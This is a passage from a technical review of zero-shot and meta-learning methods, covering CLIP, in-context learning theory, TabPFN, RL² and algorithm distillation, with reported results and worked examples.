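Mapping descriptions to image features improved results more than training in episodes did. Li and colleagues got 45.1% on AWA1 when they converted pictures into attributes, as in the zebra example, and 67.7% when they reversed the direction and kept the same scoring rule. Compressing 2,048 features into 85 attributes loses much of what separates the classes, and a few descriptions then end up nearest to pictures of many different animals. Episodes raised the 67.7% to 70.9%. Most of that gain did not depend on varying the classes, because including all 40 seen animals in every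 episode gave 69.8%.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Episode-based Prototype Generating Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, generate a prototype for each class, which is a typical point in the space of image features. The system gives a picture x the class whose prototype is nearest:

predicted class = the class k with the smallest d(x, G(a_k))

Each episode splits the seen classes into two groups. The network trains on the larger group for 100 passes. It then makes 10 passes over the other group, usually 10 classes, at one tenth the learning rate, to correct the prototypes it generates for them. This is simpler than MAML because it has no trial weights. Setting aside 15 classes worked worse on birds than setting aside 10 (69.6% against 72.4%), probably because fewer classes remained for the first stage.

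The two designs are closely related. The squared distance between a picture x and a prototype p is ‖x‖² − 2x·p + ‖p‖². Since ‖x‖² is the same for every class, the nearest prototype is the one with the highest score 2x·p − ‖p‖². This score is linear in x, so choosing the nearest prototype is the same as using a linear classifier with weights 2p and bias −‖p‖². For the first photograph in the zebra example, the scores are 1.4 for the zebra, 0.8 for the horse and −0.2 for the tiger, the same order as before.

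| What the network generates | Test | Without episodes | With episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial examples | Birds (CUB) | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Artificial examples | Animals (AWA2) | 68.1% | 77.5% |
| Classifier weights | Animals (AWA1) | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Prototypes | Birds (CUB) | 68.3% | 72.4% |
| Prototypes | Animals (AWA1) | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Prototypes | Animals (AWA2) | 71.2% | 73.4% |

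Episodes helped in every case, and most where the starting point was weakest. The rows are hard to compare with each other, partly because the side information differs. Li and colleagues got only 54.4% on birds, using 312 attributes per species. The other two teams used numerical summaries of written sentences, ten per picture in Yu and colleagues' case. People wrote those sentences while looking at photographs, including some of the test birds, so the sentences probably describe visible details better than a general list of attributes does.

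The rehearsal in all three methods is also only partly realistic, because a class that an episode sets aside has usually been a training class in earlier episodes, and the weights carry over. Li and colleagues ran a million episodes, each with 32 of the 40 animals, so each animal took part in about 800,000 of them. The network therefore practises producing classifiers from the same few descriptions again and again.

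### A new task defined by its relation to an old one

People can do a new task by relating it to a familiar one. For example, someone who has always played poker to win can lose on purpose on the first try. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a network that does something similar, where the unseen categories are tasks.

The network computes a list of numbers, called a task representation, for each task it has trained on, using either examples of the task or a short phrase such as "play poker". The representation sets the weights of the part of the network that carries out the task. A meta-mapping is a function that takes one task representation and returns another. To learn "switch to losing", the system gets pairs such as winning and losing at hearts, and winning and losing at rummy, and must convert its representation of winning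 at blackjack into one of losing at blackjack. The loss is the squared distance between the result and the representation it built by playing blackjack to lose. In another episode, the game to convert might be rummy. After training, the system applies the mapping to its representation of winning at poker, a game it has never played to lose.

Lampinen and McClelland prove that the simpler method of adding a fixed list of numbers v to every representation is not enough. For example, swapping twice between the good and bad colours in a game restores the original game, so adding v twice would have to change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero.

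The table shows their results on tasks with no training data. For polynomials, always answering zero scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. For games, the score is a percentage of what an optimal player would earn.

| New task | Meta-mapping | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed polynomial | 89.0% | 4.3% with the old representation unchanged |
| Losing at poker | 85% | About chance, from a description of the task alone |
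| Picking up objects, colours reversed | 88.0% | −92.8%, from a description alone |
| Pushing objects off a board, colours reversed | 71.7% | −79.7%, from a description alone |

Lampinen and McClelland summarize their results by saying that their model often reaches 80–90% performance without data. Performance on polynomials also stayed high, at 85.5%, when the transformation itself was new. At poker, 19 human participants earned about 64% of the optimum, both when playing to win and when told to lose.

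The agent that got a description but no meta-mapping scored negatively because it kept collecting the wrong colour. Red objects had been good and blue ones bad in all of its training, and the phrase describing the reversed game did not overcome this. The agent had only 18 training tasks from which to learn how the phrases related to the rules. On a set of simple visual concepts, where each new concept was closely related to some in training, descriptions alone worked as well as meta-mapping.

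Some of the evidence is weak. The 71.7% result for pushing objects has a 95% interval of 42% to 95%. For each of the two reversed games, the experimenters chose when to stop training based on performance on the other. Both games are unseen tasks with the same reversal, so this is a mild form of tuning on the test tasks.

### Captions in place of attribute lists

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), largely removed the need to assemble attributes and episodes by hand. It trains two networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of N captioned images. The loss falls as the cosine similarity of the N true pairs rises relative to that of the N² − N false ones. It averages two terms, one that scores each image against all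 the captions and one that scores each caption against all the images.

Suppose that at test time a photograph's cosine similarity is 0.28 with "a photo of a zebra", 0.25 with "a photo of a horse" and 0.20 with "a photo of a tiger". CLIP multiplies these similarities by a learned scale, which is at most 100, and converts the results into probabilities. If the scale is 100, the probability of a zebra is e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e²⁵ + e²⁰), or about 95%.

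This is the same kind of formula as Li and colleagues', with a text network in place of f. The text network generates the weights of a classifier, and CLIP's developers note that each training step can be seen as a small artificial classification problem with 32,768 classes, each defined by a caption and having one example. In this sense every batch resembles a training episode, though it has no inner step and sets no class aside. A caption appears only about once in each of the 32 passes through the data, whereas the animals in Li and colleagues' episodes recurred hundreds of thousands of times. Batches of web data are therefore better practice for new descriptions, although the concepts in the captions still repeat, and CLIP does best on the frequent ones.

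CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. This matched an ordinary network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples, while an earlier system of the same type got 11.5%. Writing "A photo of a" before the class name added 1.3 points, and averaging 80 phrasings added another 3.5. Adding context to the class name also settles ambiguous names, since "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds.

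Researchers can now add a class to an existing classifier with a single calculation. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, take a classifier's weights for the seen classes as the columns of a matrix W, and CLIP's text representations of the same classes as the columns of Z. They then compute

P = W Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ + λI)⁻¹

and use P z as the weights for a new class with text representation z. This is a regression from descriptions to classifier weights, and λ keeps it stable. It needs no pictures of the new class and no training episodes, though CLIP's text network did learn from captioned images, which probably included the class.

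The formula also shows which classes the model will fail on. If σ² measures how strongly the seen classes express some property, the calculation keeps a fraction σ² / (σ² + λ) of it. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of a property with σ² = 9, 20% of one with σ² = 0.25, and nothing when σ² = 0. If no seen animal has stripes, the weights for a zebra are the same as those for a plain horse. Heyden and colleagues measure how far a description lies outside what the seen classes cover. Accuracy was lower on datasets where this distance was larger on average, though they compared only four datasets.

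Attribute lists are still in use. *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (2026) describes a system that combines a neural network with logical rules. When it could answer with any of the 50 names, it scored 70.8% on the unseen animals of AWA2 and 88.2% on the seen ones. Verma, Brahma and Rai's 2019 generator scored 58.9% and 74.6%, respectively. Using image features from a newer type of network added about 12 points on animals and scenes but nothing on birds.

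### Where descriptions fail

Several experiments removed class names from CLIP's prompts to test whether it connects the words of a description with what a picture shows. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a small CLIP model scored 55.3% on ImageNet with class names alone, 59.5% with the names plus descriptions that a language model had written from them, and 15.5% with the descriptions alone. On photographs of pets, *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports 88% with names and 15% with descriptions. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) found that changing the adjectives in a prompt made little difference, while removing the names lowered scores by up to 40.5 points.

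*Real Classification by Description* (2024) directly tested how well CLIP recognises attributes. CLIP had to match a picture of a bird to one of six descriptions, such as "a bird with red wings", that differed only in the attribute. It chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Yet CLIP can name 63% of the birds in CUB when choosing among all 200 species names. It seems to rely mostly on the names, which it learned from captioned pictures, rather than on attributes of the wings and beak. For a new class whose name never appeared in a caption, it must use the attributes, which it recognises less well.

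These experiments may understate what CLIP can do with attributes. "Small, red fruit" fits several of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a person given only that phrase might fail as well, and 15.5% is far above the 0.1% that guessing would give. Gare and colleagues had CLIP score the candidate attributes against real images of each class and kept the best five. This raised accuracy to 19.4% with the language model's own attributes and to 23.8% with a larger collection. Using the whole collection and 16 pictures per class gave 45.5%. All three results required labelled pictures of the classes, so they don't meet the strict condition.

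One problem is that a description does not determine how a class will look in every image. A language model's description of a strawberry includes "red", but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing, so the description counts against the correct class. The attributes that Gare and colleagues chose from the images, such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted", fit the drawings.

The same attribute can also look different in a new class. Guo and colleagues point out that a horse's tail is hairy and straight, while a pig's is smooth and curly. "Old" means rust on a car and wrinkles on a person. A network that has learned "tail" from horses may give a pig a low score for it, so that the pig's description is no longer the nearest. Adding attributes does not fix this, because each new one can shift in the same way.

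Closely related species are harder still, because their descriptions may differ in only one or two details. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that existing class descriptions often lack the details that separate similar species, such as the exact shape of a beak. More specific descriptions helped, but a vision-language model had written them from sample pictures of each class. This is reasonable when photographs of a species exist, but impossible otherwise.

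Larger models that combine vision and language have the same weakness. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) cites several recent tests in which they did not reliably distinguish varieties within a category. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on identifying organisms at successive levels of classification. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum, the broadest group, to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models did better mainly at the broad levels. The best of the 18 got 26.9% of scientific names right, compared with 54.4% for BioCLIP-2, a model specialised in biology.

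In some of the failures at the finest level, the model may have recognized the organism but failed to recall its Latin name. Rayeed and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, with one attempt per question and no written reasoning, so the strongest current systems may do better. The comparison with the specialist model, BioCLIP-2, is probably too harsh on the general models, because its developers trained it on the same image collection that the test images came from.

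## Training a model to adapt from its context

A few labelled photographs of a bird can show details that a written description may leave out, such as the exact shape of its beak. A model can learn from such examples without any change to its weights if its training has prepared it to use examples in its input. This is called context adaptation, or in-context learning in the case of language models. The context usually contains examples of the new category, so most of the results below meet only the weaker zero-shot condition.

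Most of the models are transformers, which are neural networks that process sequences. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence retrieve information from earlier positions. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a task from the task distribution.
2. Use the task to generate a sequence, such as a series of inputs with their correct answers.
3. At each position, have the model predict the next item from the items so far, and compute the loss.
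4. Take a gradient step on the weights, then return to step 1 with another task.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout a sequence, so its predictions can improve over the sequence only if it uses the context. Minimizing the loss therefore favors weights that make the model use the context.

### Why the best prediction is a weighted average

Suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and the sequence of colours becomes the model's input. Half the training sequences come from an urn with 90% red balls and half from one with 10%. The input has no label for the urn.

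The usual loss for such predictions is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the item that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that assigned 0.9 to the colour that came up has a loss of 0.11, and one that assigned 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the predictions that make the average loss as low as possible. Let τ be the task, c the context so far, x the next item and q(x | c) the model's prediction. The average loss over all tasks, contexts and next items is

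L = Σ_τ p(τ) Σ_c p(c | τ) Σ_x p(x | c, τ) × (−log q(x | c))

By Bayes' rule, p(τ) p(c | τ) = p(c) p(τ | c). Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

L = Σ_c p(c) Σ_x m(x | c) × (−log q(x | c)), where m(x | c) = Σ_τ p(τ | c) p(x | c, τ)

Here m is the average of the predictions that fit each task, weighted by the probability of the task given the context. The model can make a different prediction for each context, so it can minimise the loss for each one separately. For a single context, the loss splits into two parts:

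Σ_x m log(1/q) = Σ_x m log(1/m) + Σ_x m log(m/q)

The 1/m term does not depend on the model. The m/q term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from m. It is never negative and equals zero only when q = m, so predicting m gives the lowest loss.

Suppose the context is a single red ball. The probability of choosing the 90% urn and drawing red is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, and for the 10% urn it is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Given the red ball, the two urns therefore have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the best prediction for another red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model can learn this prediction without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it, because 82% of the training sequences that begin with a red ball continue with another, so predicting 0.82 gives the lowest loss.

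Ortega and colleagues assume that the new task belongs to the same class as the training tasks. Their argument also requires a network flexible enough to represent the averages and a training process that finds them. To test how close real networks come, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained agents with ideal Bayesian ones on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and one could approximately simulate the other, which suggests that they carry out similar computations. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes such a network as performing amortised Bayesian inference, meaning that most of the computation happens during training and the network then answers without working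 through the possible tasks one by one.

### An urn outside the training range

Suppose the model is tested on an urn with 60% red balls, and 6 of the first 10 balls are red. A predictor that assumes the urn is one of the two training urns starts from even odds. Each red ball multiplies the odds of the 90% urn by 9, and each blue ball divides them by 9. After six reds and four blues, the odds are 9² = 81 to 1 in favor of the 90% urn, so the predicted probability of red is (81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 = 0.89.

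A different predictor might allow any proportion of red balls and treat all proportions as equally likely at the start. After n reds in t draws, its probability for red is (n + 1)/(t + 2), which here is 7/12, or 0.58.

| Context | Assumes a training urn | Allows any proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 red in 10 draws | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 12 red in 20 draws | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Very many draws, 60% red | 0.90 | 0.60 |

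Extra evidence brings the flexible predictor closer to the truth, but it makes the predictor that assumes a training urn more certain of a wrong answer. After 20 draws, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favor of the 90% urn. On the urn actually being drawn from, a prediction of 0.89 has an average loss of 0.95 per draw, compared with 0.67 for a prediction of 0.58. A model that ignored the context and always predicted 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, so it would do better than the predictor that assumes a training urn.

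On the training urns, the flexible predictor is the worse of the two. After a single red ball, the best prediction for the probability that the next ball is red is 0.82, but the flexible predictor gives only 2/3. A model trained only on these two urns until its loss is as low as possible will therefore learn the predictor that fails on the new urn.

### Memorising and generalising

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls these two ways of predicting the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, and uses the context just to work out which of them it has been given. The generalising predictor considers every task that the source of the training tasks could have produced.

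They trained transformers on predicting draws from urns with several colours of ball, on linear regression (predicting a number as a weighted sum of inputs) and on a simple classification problem. In each experiment they fixed a set of D tasks, drew all the training sequences from it, and measured whether the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the memorising or the generalising predictor.

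Transformers trained on few tasks came to match the memorising predictor, while those trained on many tasks came to match the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first generalised and then shifted towards memorising as training continued, which researchers call transient generalisation. The shift lowers the loss on the training tasks while performance on new tasks gets worse, so it can't be detected from the training loss.

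Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In their model, a transformer's output is a mixture of the two predictors, and the memorising one has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C is a penalty for its extra complexity, which grows with the number of tasks because the predictor has to store every one of them. The constants α and γ describe how fast training favours the predictor with the lower loss. Early in training N is small, the penalty dominates, and the transformer generalises. The weights are equal when η = 0, which happens at

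N* = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

For example, with α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 20, the switch happens after 200² = 40,000 steps. If adding tasks raises C to 40, it happens after 160,000 steps. Adding tasks also tends to bring the two predictors' answers closer together, and if ΔL falls to 0.05 as well, the switch happens after 640,000 steps. If the two predictors were almost identical on the training tasks, the switch might never happen.

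The formula matched the transformers closely with only three constants, which the researchers fitted using 11 training runs. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions across many settings. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented as a smaller penalty for complexity.

The account covers only problems in which two predictors explain nearly all the behaviour, and the researchers fitted it mainly to sequences from the training tasks. They also estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, which may be a poor guide to how hard the predictor is for a network to learn. Still, the account explains a puzzling result. The averaging argument implies that the memorising predictor has the lowest loss on a finite set of training tasks, so a transformer that generalises to new tasks has not reached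 that minimum.

### What the network computes

The two predictors also correspond to different mechanisms inside a transformer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To find which parts of a network mattered, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

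When the network generalised, it used a circuit called an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them. In the sequence A B D A C A B A, the states after the first three As are B, C and B, so the circuit gives B a probability of about 2/3 as the next state. This works for any chain, including one the network was not trained on. When the network memorised, a different circuit combined information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain, and later layers used the summary to retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. Identifying a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating the probabilities from scratch, so the memorising circuit predicts well earlier in the sequence.

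Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorised the chains without ever forming the induction head. They attribute this to competition between memorising and forming the induction head, which takes about the same time however many chains there are. Between the thresholds, the network generalised for a while and then memorised. Near the upper threshold, halving the distance to it made the period of generalisation about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, they suggest, the network has no room to store the chains and generalises indefinitely.

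That suggestion is hard to confirm because experiments have finite length. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, which is consistent with either a long delay or a permanent limit. The difference may not matter to a developer if training ends before the model switches to memorising.

In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) work out exactly how training proceeds in a much simpler network with one attention layer. The network learns linear regression with D inputs, and D(D + 1) of its weights affect the answer. Training adjusts some combinations of these weights faster than others, at rates that depend on the training examples. With D = 20, there are 420 such weights. If training has only 200 examples, each with its own task, at least 220 combinations receive no information. With too few tasks, this network leaves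 part of the general method unlearned, however long training lasts.

### Tasks beyond the training range

The diversity of training tasks depends on their range as well as their number. A thousand urns that all contain between 85% and 95% red balls cover a narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests how wide the range has to be before a transformer can handle tasks outside it.

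Their tasks were again linear regression. Each task is a list of ten numbers, w, and the answer to an input x is y = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀, sometimes with noise. Every w has length 1, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere, which is all the points within an angle φ of a chosen pole. The researchers trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180°, where 180° is the whole sphere, and tested each on tasks at every angle from the pole.

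For example, in two dimensions, suppose that the pole is (1, 0), the training tasks lie within 45° of it, and the new task is w = (−0.6, 0.8), which is 127° from the pole. In the context, the input (1, 0) gives −0.6 and the input (0, 1) gives 0.8. These two examples determine w, so the answer for the input (2, 1) is 2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 = −0.4. A learner limited to tasks from the cap uses the closest one, (0.71, 0.71), and answers about 2.1.

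The ideal Bayesian learner for a given cap has this limitation because its estimate of w is a weighted average of points in the cap. An average of different points on a sphere falls inside the sphere, so the estimate can never equal a point on the surface outside the cap, however many examples the context contains.

Transformers trained on caps wider than about 120° did equally well on tasks from anywhere on the sphere. Those trained on narrower caps did well only on tasks from the cap, although from 45° upwards they did better on the far side of the sphere than the ideal Bayesian learner could. The threshold rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy, but stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or used two or three layers instead of ten.

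Above the threshold, the transformers performed much like ordinary least squares, the standard method of solving for w from the examples alone. Below it, specialised transformers beat least squares on short contexts. With five examples and ten unknown numbers, many values of w fit the data equally well, and assuming that w lies near the pole helps choose among them.

This is consistent with the averaging argument, because the training loss depends only on the contexts that occur in training. Without noise, a long context from outside the cap never occurs in training, so the loss doesn't determine what the network does with one. Why transformers learn a method that works on such contexts is an open question. Goddard and colleagues ask what assumption about the tasks would make the transformers' behaviour ideal.

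The result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The transformers extended their method to the small remainder, though that remainder contains the tasks least like the pole. The number of training tasks also mattered. In a further 480 training runs with between 4 and 2,048 tasks, transformers trained on few tasks from a wide cap failed even on new tasks from inside the cap.

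Other kinds of change may be harder to adapt to. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs x came from a different distribution, when the rule connecting examples to answers changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. They suspect that training on more varied inputs would help with the change in input distribution, and they found some evidence for this.

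### When the model ignores the context

Suppose the 90% urn is gold, the 10% urn is silver, and the input now includes the urn's colour. The model can predict the right proportion from the colour alone, so training doesn't push it to use the draws. Given a copper urn, it won't have learned how to infer the proportion from them.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. In the extreme case, I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0, which means that once the input x and the weights θ are known, the examples D in the context carry no information about the model's prediction ŷ. The memorising predictor, by contrast, needs the context to identify the task.

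In one test, a network had to predict the angle through which an object had turned from a reference position. The reference is a convention that differs between objects, so a network can only work it out for a new object from examples. With 50 training objects, a network can memorise every reference and recognise each object from its picture. Networks that did this had lower training error than those that learned to use the examples.

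The standard remedy is to design the tasks so that no single fixed answer suits them all. In image classification, a developer can shuffle the labels, so that the same character is class 3 in one training episode and class 11 in the next. A model that ignores the examples then does no better than chance. Shuffling can also produce very many tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* cites an experiment that made up to 2²⁴ tasks, about 17 million, from one collection of handwritten digits by shuffling the labels and randomly transforming the pictures.

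Shuffling isn't always possible. If each task is a patient, the inputs are symptoms and the answers are prescriptions, the developer can't assign prescriptions at random. Yin and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss:

loss + β × KL(distribution of the weights ‖ standard normal distribution)

The penalty on the weights that don't take part in adaptation limits how much those weights can store about particular tasks, so the model has to get the missing information from the examples. If the penalty's coefficient β is too small, the model still memorises, and if it is too large, the weights can't store enough to do the task at all.

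The table shows results for image classification without shuffling, where every class kept the same label throughout training. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and MiniImageNet contains photographs.

| Test | Guessing | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example each | 5% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 5% | 50.7% | 94.1% |
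| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 20% | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 20% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

On photographs, the penalty does little more than keep the method from failing. A baseline without meta-learning, which gives each picture the label of the most similar example, scored 41.1% with one example and 51.0% with five.

The problem also affects models that adapt from the context without changing their weights. On the rotation test, one such model had a mean squared error of 8.48, which fell to 2.89 with the penalty. Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting that discourages large weights, reduced the error only to 6.86. A developer can detect the problem by testing the model on its training tasks with the examples removed. If accuracy stays high, the model isn't using the examples.

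### Learning from tables

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing values in one column of a table, such as whether each patient has a certain disease. It is a practical example of how well context adaptation can work. It takes the whole table as context, including the rows with known answers, and fills in the rest in a single pass with its weights fixed, whereas the usual approach is to train a new model for each table.

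Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* on about 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones. For each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers into it, and applies a function and some noise at each link. It then picks some points in the network as the columns and another as the answer, adds difficulties such as missing values, and hides some of the answers for the model to predict. In a simple example, A is a random number, B is 2A plus noise, and the answer is "yes" when B is above 1. If the table shows A but not B, the model has to learn from the rows whose answers are shown that a larger A makes "yes" more likely.

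By the averaging argument, the ideal prediction is an average over every process the program could have used, weighted by each process's probability given the known rows. No one could calculate this directly for processes this varied, but a network can learn to approximate it. The program keeps generating new tables, so the model gains little by memorizing any of them. Training on synthetic tables also prevents the leaks that affect tests of image models, because no test table can be in the training data.

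Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 for classification, and CatBoost, its strongest rival, averaged 0.752. The gap was smaller for predicting numbers, where TabPFN averaged 0.923 and CatBoost 0.872, and CatBoost did better on some datasets.

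Prior Labs, which develops the system, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the current version handles much larger tables, with a million rows and 6,000 columns, and ranks first on all seven collections of tests the company used. On ordinary tables, models of this kind have overtaken the decision-tree methods that were the default choice for decades.

The remaining weaknesses appear when the known rows differ from the rows to predict, as when a hospital wants predictions based on other hospitals' records or a shop wants to predict next year's sales from last year's. In one benchmark that includes such cases, carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still lead on tables with new groups, tables where the rows to predict come later in time, and very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on new groups and later times when the tables have at most 100,000 rows, so size explains part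 of the gap.

Prior Labs had shifted its synthetic tables towards grouped data, very wide tables and columns with many categories, and the new version improved on the old one for all of these. But the company also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the wider range of training tasks. The advantage may also be smaller in some fields, such as medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that the two performed equally well.

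### From small experiments to language models

Language models train by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text rarely states what process produced it. The averaging argument therefore applies to them too, and the best prediction is a weighted average over the sources that could have produced the text so far. But nobody can list the tasks in a collection of web pages or give the probability of each, so researchers cannot use the formula to make predictions and check them against the model.

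Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. The distinction between the two predictors makes this question more precise, because recognising a task corresponds to the memorising predictor and learning it afresh corresponds to the generalising one. The small experiments suggest that a model may do some of each, and that the balance can change during training.

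It is much less clear where a large model falls between memorising and generalising. Web text contains far more varied tasks than any of these experiments, which should favour generalising. But large language models are also far bigger networks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Results from small transformers can't show which effect is stronger. The thresholds don't carry over either, since tasks such as translating and summarising have no obvious angle between them. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited by its use of simple functions and that similarity between tasks is hard to measure in general.

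The mechanisms may carry over better to language models. Gibson and colleagues chose Markov chains partly because earlier work had found the same features, including induction heads, in models trained on natural language. But an induction head only retrieves what followed earlier matches in the context, and a language model does much more than that with a long prompt.

To test whether a model estimates a new rule from examples or only chooses among familiar tasks, a tester can invent a rule that resembles a familiar one but gives different answers, such as sorting film reviews by whether they mention the weather, and then add examples step by step. A model that is only choosing among familiar tasks may settle on sorting the reviews by whether they are favourable, and further examples will help little. If the model is estimating the rule, its accuracy should keep rising as examples are added.

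## Training an agent to adapt by trial and error

Unlike a model that learns from demonstrations, an agent in a new environment has to produce its own examples, because its context fills up with the results of its actions. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it gathers useful information in a new one and then acts on it. The methods below all use context adaptation, which many researchers call in-context reinforcement learning in this setting. These methods' results meet only the weaker zero-shot condition.

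### What one pull is worth

Suppose a slot machine, or bandit, has two arms. One pays 1 point 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It pulls the left arm first and earns 0.5 on average. If the left arm pays, the calculation is the same as for the urns after one red ball, and pulling it again earns 0.82 on average. If it pays nothing, the right arm is the good one with probability 0.9, and switching also earns 0.82. The first pull therefore raises the expected payoff of the second from 0.5 to 0.82.

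The agent gives up no reward to get this information, because it has to pull some arm anyway. If a third arm always gives 0.6, an agent with only one pull left should choose it. With two pulls left, choosing that arm twice gives 1.2, while trying an uncertain arm first gives 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32. Exploring loses 0.1 on the first pull and gains 0.22 on the second. If the agent discounts the second pull by γ, exploring is better only when 0.22γ > 0.1, which requires γ above about 0.45. An agent trained to maximize the reward from each pull separately would never explore.

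### RL²

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained agents to maximize their total reward over several trials of the same task.

1. Draw a task, such as a maze with a hidden target, from the task distribution.
2. Let the agent attempt it for n trials. The task stays the same, but each trial starts afresh.
3. At every step, give the agent the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for the end of a trial. The agent is a recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, with each input. The hidden state carries over from one trial to the next.
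4. After the last trial, erase the hidden state. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights so that the total discounted reward over all n trials rises.
5. Return to step 1 with another task.

The name refers to two levels of reinforcement learning, a slow one that trains the weights and a fast one that the trained network carries out in its hidden state. At test time only the hidden state changes. The network learns to explore without being programmed to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising reward over several trials gives the agent a reason to explore early, because what it finds in the first trial helps in all the later ones.

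Duan and colleagues tested this on bandits with payout rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. They compared it with the Gittins index, a method that is optimal when pulls continue forever and later rewards count for less. The table gives the average total reward.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
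| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind on the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it then did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but the slow algorithm used to train it had not found it.

They also trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes that it saw through a camera, with two trials in each. In new mazes of the same size, successful attempts took 52 steps on average in the first trial and 39 in the second. The agent did not improve further over three more trials, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and these figures come from the best training run.

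### Algorithm distillation

If imitation can succeed where the slow algorithm fails, a network might also learn to adapt by imitating other learners. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this in three stages.

1. Train a separate ordinary agent on each of many tasks, and save its whole learning history, meaning every observation, action and reward from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy.
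2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The loss is

   L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t)

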